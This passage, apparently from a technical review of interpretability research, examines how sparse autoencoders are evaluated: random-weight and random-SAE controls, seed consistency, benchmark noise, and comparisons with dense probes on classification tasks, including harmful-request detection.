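One cause of the poor control may be that a stronger feature hides a weaker one, which Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. In one attention head, the indirect object and the subject mattered about equally to the model's answer, but the vectors for the indirect object were slightly longer. Across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned latents for many indirect objects and hardly any subjects. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object vectors, the SAEs began to find more subjects. Occlusion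 is a natural result of training on squared error, which favours large components.

### SAGE: fewer SAEs and no known circuit

Makelov's test takes a lot of work to repeat because it requires a task whose mechanism is already known and a separate SAE for every place where the mechanism operates. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both requirements in *SAGE*.

To find where to build supervised dictionaries, they compare pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute. For each connection between attention heads, they estimate how much the model's answer would change if the signal from the second prompt replaced the signal from the first. They multiply the difference between the two signals by how sensitive the answer is to the signal, so a few runs of the model are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. They average these estimates over 250 pairs, keep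 the connections with the largest effects, and build the dictionaries there from 10,000 prompts.

SAGE reuses SAEs for the residual stream instead of training one for each head. Each head adds its output to that stream, so an SAE that reconstructs the stream well should have latents for whatever the head contributes. SAGE selects the active latents whose decoder directions align best with the head's output and calculates new strengths for them by least squares.

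On the task with Mary and John, the supervised dictionaries made the intended edit over 90% of the time. Two SAEs, with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, mostly failed. Even 16 edits had little effect on the subject or the order of the names, although the wider SAE improved somewhat on the indirect object.

Venhoff and colleagues then tested a task with no previously mapped circuit, in which the model must notice and continue a repeated pattern of names. Supervised edits succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For the attribute that gave the clearest results on Gemma, Gemma Scope SAEs reached 40 to 50% with 16 edits. With two edits, the SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases and the one with 16,000 in about 5%. Greater width therefore helped here, although it lowered SCR scores for most designs in SAEBench.

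SAGE's shortcut makes these failures harder to interpret. The least-squares step replaces the strengths that the SAE's encoder would have given, and a latent that works well for the whole residual stream may describe one head's output badly. Some of the gap between SAEs and supervised dictionaries could come from this step. But Makelov and colleagues found a similar gap without it, using SAEs trained for each location.

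A person still has to define the attributes and write prompts that vary each one while keeping the others fixed. This is feasible for names in a template but much harder for a task such as judging whether an argument is sound, where nobody knows which attributes the model uses.

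## Checking scores against random controls and noise

An SAE's score means little unless we know what a useless SAE would score on the same test and how much the score varies between runs. Makelov and colleagues used SAEs with random decoder directions as the useless SAE. Researchers have since built random controls for most of the standard metrics, and a 2026 audit of SAEBench measured the noise in six of those metrics.

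### Language models with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned nothing from text, so no SAE can find learned features in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such models to test explanation scores. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in four kinds of version:

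- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised:** random numbers replace the trained weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals in each matrix. One variant also randomises the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, and another keeps the trained ones.
- **Initial:** the model as it was before training began.
- **Noise input:** the trained model, except that each token enters as a new random vector every time it occurs, so even "the" never looks the same twice.

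They explained 100 latents per SAE, scored the explanations by fuzzing, and reported the results as AUC. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise-input version scored near 0.5, about what guessing would give. Explained variance also separated the noise-input version from the others more clearly than it separated trained from random. The scores overlapped less for small models. At 70 million parameters, the random versions scored relatively low, and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models.

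A random network can produce understandable latents because its input is already orderly. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z holds the few strengths that aren't zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths haven't, so an SAE can find a sparse description as easily as before. A latent that is active on one particular word will remain, and is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random ReLU networks make their inputs sparser, but they don't say which effect matters more in language models.

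They then measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. If p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on a given token, the entropy is

H = −(sum over tokens of p × ln p)

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which would be expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay low. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, though. The noise-input version also had high entropy, because its latents aren't tied to particular tokens and so respond to many of them.

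Heap and colleagues show, in one family of models, that a high average explanation score can come from latents for single words. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Random weights were a much stricter control on chess, where SAEs trained on a random model recovered almost none of the board. To reconstruct a board, a network has to work out information that the text doesn't state, whereas an explanation can describe any pattern.

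### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions on the same text:

- The **Frozen Decoder** has random decoder directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The **Soft-Frozen Decoder** also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
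- The **Frozen Encoder** has random encoder weights, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

If the standard measures reward learned features, ordinary SAEs should beat all three easily. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
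|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The ordinary SAE had an explanation score of 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88, in a test where half of the texts activated the latent. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. These figures come from a single run with 200 latents per SAE.

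The paper's abstract says that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But these scores come from different baselines, the Frozen Decoder on probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder on RAVEL, and no single baseline came close on every measure. The paper also reports significance tests across three model layers, two SAE designs and five restricted versions of each. Ordinary SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21, and on RAVEL in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that ordinary and restricted SAEs perform equally well.

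The three baselines also test different things. Sparse probing and explanation scores use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. The Frozen Decoder's encoder is fully trained, so its 0.69 on probing doesn't show that random latents can detect concepts. The Frozen Encoder is the relevant control for these two measures. It did clearly worse than the ordinary SAE but far better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

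The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (new direction)

where the new direction is at right angles to the old one. If training points the new part at a feature, the latent's cosine with that feature will be about 0.6. For a random direction it would be about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than one chance in 10³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any latent, but by this they mean a perfect match, and a cosine of 0.6 is enough to be useful. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still leaves a new part of 0.31, and the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. So the result shows that RAVEL tolerates very inexact directions, which is a real weakness in a test of whether an SAE has found the right ones.

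On the other two layers, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, every RAVEL score was between 0.48 and 0.54, for both ordinary and restricted SAEs. An edit that changes nothing can score about 0.5, so these similar scores probably mean the test wasn't working on those layers.

### What a tie with a random control means

Suppose that an ordinary SAE and its Frozen Encoder version both score 0.70 on some measure. The score is no evidence that the trained encoder found anything, because a random one did as well. The trained encoder may still be better in ways that the measure can't detect, so Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on several seeds where possible, and comparing the design's score with the baselines' scores on each measure separately.

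A completely untrained SAE is easier to detect. Chanin made two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope SAE. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold set to match the original's L0.

| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
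| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

These scores come from a shortened version of the tests, so they differ from the audit's other figures. Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or explanation scores, which confirms that neither measure tests decoder directions. An SAE could do well on both and still be useless for editing. The random SAE did worse than the original on all five measures, and also on sae-probes, the larger set of probing tasks. Its explanation score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "inactive", which is 0.71. Its probing score of 0.744 is more misleading, because someone who saw it without the control might think it came from a weak but working SAE.

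TPP's result is less secure than the others, because the original's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three repeats.

### Whether the same latents come back

If latents are the model's own features, an SAE retrained from a different random seed should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs of 131,000 latents on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several SAE designs, and TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs even at equal sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

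A more detailed study found higher agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE they calculated

reappearance rate = (other SAEs with a latent whose cosine with it is at least 0.7) / 95

A latent with a counterpart in 76 of the other 95 SAEs has a rate of 0.80. The average rate was about 0.75, and most latents were near 0 or 1. About half were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and about a tenth were unstable, with a rate of 0.05 or less. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, which came from a different model, place in the network and width. A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold for treating two latents as the same, and a stricter one lowers the stable share.

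Consistency depended heavily on the design:

| | L0 | Explained variance | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52 | 9.8 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52 | 9.7 |

With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK SAEs fell but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much consistency between training runs matters. Chanin cites a position paper in which Song and colleagues argue that the field should make it a priority. Their argument is strongest for anyone who wants to name a latent and treat it as part of the model, since a latent that appears with only one seed looks like an accident of training.

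Gerasimov and colleagues give reasons to worry less about unstable latents. These latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they were active. Their explanations also described more superficial things: the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

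Instability may also arise when several descriptions are equally good. You can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east of a point, or by its distance north-east and north-west. Similarly, two SAEs can cover the same plane with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with synthetic 32-dimensional data, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different seeds spanned similar regions of the activation space. However, these regions have an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so some of the similarity would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

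Two SAEs can have low agreement even if all their latents are correct. If a model had 100,000 features and each SAE learned a random 30,000 of them, the two would share only about 30% of their latents. SAEs can also agree because they share an error. The training loss rewards feature absorption, so every seed may learn the same faulty "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs. ReLU SAEs were by far the most consistent in this study, yet they did worse than every other design on most of SAEBench.

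Consistency passes a test that explanation scores failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but explanations of the latents could still get high detection scores. They also built a new SAE by collecting latents from many runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench.

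### Scoring the same SAE twice

An SAE's benchmark score also varies slightly between runs, even when the SAE hasn't changed, because the tests randomly choose texts, latents and starting weights for their probes. In the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin measured this variation by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times on each of six measures.

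| | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
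| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when someone scores two SAEs once each and compares the results. If a single score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, because both vary. For a known s, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. But five repeats give only a rough estimate of s, and the t-distribution, which allows for this, raises the 1.96 to 2.78. So

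smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93 × s

Suppose a new design scores 0.194 on SCR with 10 latents ablated and an old one scores 0.174. The gap of 0.02 is below the smallest reliable gap of 0.031, so it is too small to tell which design is better. The problem is worse for TPP with 10 latents. Its standard deviation was 0.010, which makes the smallest reliable gap 0.039, larger than the average score of 0.025.

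Averaging several repeats makes smaller gaps detectable. With S repeats for each SAE, the multiplier is t × √(2/S), where t comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. It is about 2.3 for three repeats and 1.5 for five. The audit reports 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from its own formula and would make gaps look more reliable than they are. With three repeats each, the SCR gap of 0.02 would just pass, since the threshold is 2.3 × 0.008, or about 0.018.

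These thresholds are only a guide, because the standard deviations varied by up to a factor of two among four SAEs from three model families. They also cover only the noise in the test, and retraining a design with a new seed adds more variation.

### Scores during training

As an SAE trains, its score on a good measure should generally improve. Chanin trained four SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points over 1.5 billion tokens. Scores rose for reconstruction, both kinds of probing, explanations and RAVEL's combined disentanglement measure. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents ablated fell for all four SAEs. TPP scores rose when the test ablated 10 latents or fewer and fell at 50 or more. SCR scores fell even at 10 latents for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

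Chanin regards this as a clear fault in the measures. That is probably right, but the falling score could also partly reflect a real change in the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases during training, and if a concept becomes spread over more latents, ablating a fixed number will remove less of it. The tests on synthetic data, described below, matter because they don't depend on this assumption.

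The audit uses the same four SAEs to test how well each measure can tell SAEs apart. It divides the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the random movement of each score from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than this random movement.

- Mean squared error had a ratio of 14.
- sae-probes had ratios of 5.4 to 6.6, the best apart from the reconstruction measures.
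- SAEBench's original sparse probing had ratios of 2.8 to 4.2.
- SCR with up to 20 latents had ratios of 3.5 to 3.9, better than RAVEL at 2.6 and explanation scores at 1.8.
- TPP with 10 latents was among the weakest, between 1.1 and 1.6.

SCR's problem is therefore not mainly noise, at least with few latents. It distinguishes SAEs fairly consistently, but perhaps by the wrong property.

Most researchers compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. To imitate that, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used, with three seeds for each variant. Only seven of 34 scores showed a reliable difference between the variants: four related to reconstruction, sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL. For SCR with 20 latents, 68% of the variation came from the training seed and 15% from the variant, so if someone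 had trained each variant once and chosen the best, the choice would have depended mostly on the seed.

The results for these variants also depended on the measure used. The measures' rankings of them had an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs that differed more. The variants may be about equally good at finding features, in which case even a perfect measure wouldn't separate them. Finding out whether they are requires tests with a known answer.

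### Comparing the measures with the truth

Chanin used the synthetic data of SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEs with higher scores really are better. The 35 SAEs covered five designs and seven values of L0, and each had 4,096 latents. Because the true features are known, Chanin could compute each SAE's MCC, which measures how well its directions match those of the true features. The audit imitates the benchmark's tasks using these features. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is, and an SCR task treats one feature as the intended concept and another as the unwanted cue.

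The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the MCC. The probing rows use 16 latents.

| | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.87 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, 100 latents | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 |

Sparse probing did best overall, but it is more useful for identifying bad SAEs than for ranking good ones, because its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE recognised single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

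TPP with 10 latents had no relation to the MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with the F1 score for whether latents activate at the right times. TPP was more closely related to the MCC when the tasks used rare features that the SAEs were too small to represent, which suggests that it responds to something other than latent quality.

SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated, but a perfect SAE included in the audit scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The perfect SAE's latents were the 4,096 most common true features, with exactly the right activations. It scored lower possibly because a perfect SAE may need only one or two latents for the unwanted cue, so ablating ten could also remove latents that help with the intended task. With 50 or more latents ablated, better SAEs got lower scores.

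The audit repeated the test on three altered versions of the synthetic data, and SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This range is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can easily be 0.5 too high or too low by chance.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and to report sae-probes, which was the steadiest of the six measures. This is probably largely because sae-probes has more tasks, so accidents in single data sets average out over all 113. However, it measures only detection, as the shuffled decoder showed.

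The audit's tests on training and on similar variants used only one layer of one language model, and its four-SAE comparison used one training seed per SAE. It used three seeds per Matryoshka variant, the fewest that allow seed noise to be separated out, and those SAEs trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may not have finished improving. The comparison with ground truth covered only synthetic features that are single directions, and it left out explanation scores and RAVEL, which need real text. The audit didn't examine absorption or unlearning.

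### The case for Matryoshka SAEs without SCR and TPP

SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led or nearly led. The lead on SCR was probably not noise. A 30% advantage over a score of 0.26, the audit's average for 20 latents, is 0.08, well above the smallest reliable gap of about 0.03. But if SCR can rank a perfect SAE below ordinary ones, a reliable lead on it doesn't show that an SAE is better. The same problem undermines the finding that Matryoshka SAEs improve on SCR with width while most designs get worse.

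Absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing remain. Absorption gives the strongest evidence, because the margin was 30 to 40% and the design has a clear reason to reduce absorption. However, that evidence comes from first-letter spelling, and nobody has audited the measure in the same way. RAVEL has very little noise, so even a small lead would be repeatable. But the Soft-Frozen Decoder's success shows that a high RAVEL score doesn't require accurate directions. Sparse probing adds little, because the designs scored close together and SAEBench's version needs a gap of 0.035 to tell them apart when it uses one latent.

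So the claim that Matryoshka SAEs suffer less absorption is still well supported, and the evidence for the broader claim that they separate concepts better now comes mainly from RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues did not include Matryoshka SAEs in their language model experiments. Training the three restricted versions of a Matryoshka SAE and scoring them on absorption and RAVEL would show how much of the advantage comes from what the latents learn.

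## Comparing with ordinary probes on classification tasks

Someone who wants to detect harmful requests to a chatbot needs to know whether a classifier built on an SAE's latents makes fewer mistakes than one built without an SAE, not whether the SAE has found the model's own features. Evaluators train both classifiers on the same labelled examples and compare them on new texts. The classifier without an SAE is usually a linear probe on the full activation, often called a dense probe because it can use every coordinate.

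### Why an SAE might help or hurt

An activation usually has thousands of coordinates, so a dense probe has thousands of weights. With fewer training examples than coordinates, it can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. It may therefore rely on chance patterns in the training set. A probe limited to a few latents has fewer ways to fit such patterns, and if each latent stands for one concept, those it uses should be the relevant ones.

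On the other hand, an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they lose some of the information it has. Restricting the probe to a few latents loses more. Sparsity also doesn't always protect against accidental cues. If every harmless training example is a question and every harmful one is a command, a latent for question marks will be among the first that the probe selects.

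An SAE probe should therefore have its best chance of beating a dense probe when the training data are scarce or misleading, because dense probes are most likely to make mistakes then.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues built their 113 tasks to test this idea. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where dense probes did best, and used SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. They tried five ordinary methods on the activations:

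- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the main principal components;
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- small neural networks.

Each method had ten possible settings. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with widths of about 16,000, 131,000 or one million. Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest L0 available at each width because it gave the best probes.

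They call their way of comparing the methods the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train every method and measure its AUC on validation examples, which it did not see in training.
2. Choose the ordinary method with the best validation AUC, and record its AUC on a separate test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, choose again by validation AUC, and record the new winner's test AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

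Suppose that logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, and that an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. If we choose the method with the higher validation AUC, adding the SAE probe lowers the test AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. If we chose by test AUC instead, we would keep logistic regression. But then adding SAE probes could never lower the result, and trying enough of them would produce an apparent gain by luck alone.

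The method is biased against SAEs, because when several SAE probes are among the candidates, one may win on validation by luck and then do worse on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the ordinary methods still won. A smaller bias favours SAEs, since they chose the L0 and the number of latents (16 or 128) partly from test results.

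### Results in easy and hard conditions

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
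| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain, but wins on some datasets |
| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed direct comparisons because the validation examples no longer represented the test examples well. With label noise, the validation labels were wrong too, and with covariate shift, the validation texts resembled the training texts instead of the test texts.

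SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 datasets in some of the hard conditions, but this is weak evidence of their quality, because several methods often had perfect validation scores when training sets were very small, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAEs. They repeated all the tests except covariate shift on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different collection, and again found no average gain, although SAEs did clearly better on a few tasks.

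An SAE probe can therefore be the best choice for a particular task, but validation scores did not identify such tasks reliably enough to improve average performance.

The covariate-shift test is the weakest of the five because it had only eight tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the test texts in three tasks and altered the names in another three, for instance by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two tasks were existing, harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests.

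They also tested whether the poor results came from latents that tracked accidental cues. For three of the tasks, they had one language model describe the eight selected latents and another, OpenAI's o1, rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the new texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment, but the method failed for recognising politicians. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change in texts.

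The ranking was also unreliable. On the French texts about living rooms, the latent that o1 ranked last was described as responding to laboratory equipment, but its AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the living room latent. With 300 test examples split evenly between the classes, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference is probably noise. The gain of 0.024 from pruning could be noise too.

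### Early gains that disappeared

Several results seemed to favor SAEs until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines. The clearest case concerns information spread over many tokens. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a set of texts about biological weapons. For the SAE probes, they used each latent's highest activation in the text, and for the baseline, they used the highest value of each residual-stream coordinate. But a single coordinate's highest value means little, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works badly.

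They replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and gives a text with activations x₁, x₂, … the score

a₁(x₁ · v) + a₂(x₂ · v) + …

where the weight aₜ is exp(xₜ · q) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The vector q decides which tokens count, and v decides what to look for in them.

When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. The paper reports 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and none of them matches a whole number of wins out of 60. The rise and fall therefore depend on a handful of datasets, though letting only the SAE probes use the whole text would have been unfair with any number of datasets.

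Two other apparent gains involved finding faults in datasets. The latent exposed wrong labels in the grammar task, but logistic regression's predictions also conflicted with many of the same labels. The researchers also found the punctuation cue in the task of recognising AI-written text with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

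The grammar latent was still right more often than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels were probably wrong. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, and if their overall accuracy was the same, the latent must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels. It would be the better choice only for finding bad labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues still see some practical advantages in SAEs for this kind of work. Websites already provide descriptions of the latents, and a set of latents can reveal several cues at once, while a single probe direction mixes them together.

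### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more detailed study of a single task, recognising harmful intent in requests to a chat model. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The team also made some harmful prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the prompt contained. A classifier therefore couldn't succeed just by looking for dangerous words.

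The final test used prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless changes that had not appeared in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test, all run through layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team expected SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, but they did worse:

- **The dense probe** had an AUC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.
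- **Probes with one latent** were much worse and could not even fit the training data. The best of them came close to the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts in some cases.
- **Probes with several latents** closed most of the gap from about five latents upwards, and with about 20 they could fit the training data. They also did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but clearly less well on unfamiliar ones.

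The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that this hurt performance, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations. The extra training closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

They also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, to see whether the SAEs had lost relevant information. With the original SAEs, the probes scored 0.0018 lower than on the real activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. A fall in AUC from 0.999 to 0.951 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, instead of one in 1,000. An evaluator who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed this loss. With SAEs trained further on conversations, the loss on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

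This test could not have shown a meaningful advantage for SAEs, because the dense probe's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. While inspecting SAE latents, the team noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they cleaned up such differences before the final comparison. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have relied on these differences and done worse. The team thinks it could probably have found them without SAEs, given more time.

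After these results, the team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They also cite other negative results and known problems such as feature absorption and low sensitivity. They planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, but they suspect that the field has invested too much in them. They now think studying why SAEs fail is more useful than further improving the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity.

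The team has produced SAEs since then. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the post, is the first author of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which provides public SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used one of these SAEs, for the 27-billion-parameter model, to study classifiers of malicious prompts.

### What the gap says about SAEs

Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an SAE decomposes activations well. In his view, even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones.

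For example, suppose a perfect SAE has separate latents for weapons, drugs and fraud, and that the harmful training prompts are all about weapons and drugs. A sparse probe will select those two latents and miss every request for help with fraud. A dense probe may find a direction that all three kinds of request share, and so detect the fraud requests too. The sparse probe would then do worse than the dense probe even though the SAE is perfect.

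Marks thinks a fair test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the classifier may use, as SHIFT did. Otherwise the comparison ignores the main advantage of latents, that people can understand them. The experiment in which o1 ranked latents was a small test of this kind, covering three tasks, and it gave only modest gains. A careful person might do better than a language model relying on automatically written descriptions.

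Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly worse than the dense probe's. He thinks a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAE is poor. He also stressed that this test was only one of several reasons he changed his mind, along with failures on other tasks and the difficulty of finding convincing successes.

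The two positions partly concern different claims. Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure is weak evidence against recovery, for the reason in the fraud example. But his objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions, which were dense and still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. That result is direct evidence that the SAEs lost relevant information. The reason for the failure matters less for the claim of usefulness, since someone who needs a classifier now should start with an ordinary dense probe.

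A reader of the post also objected that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then do worse than a probe trained on the labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would better test whether an SAE has recovered the model's concept, though it would still need a dense probe as a baseline.

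### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that SAEs' poor results on unfamiliar data are no reason to give up on sparse features. They point out that linear probes can also fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. Suppose that three features have directions 120° apart in a plane:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

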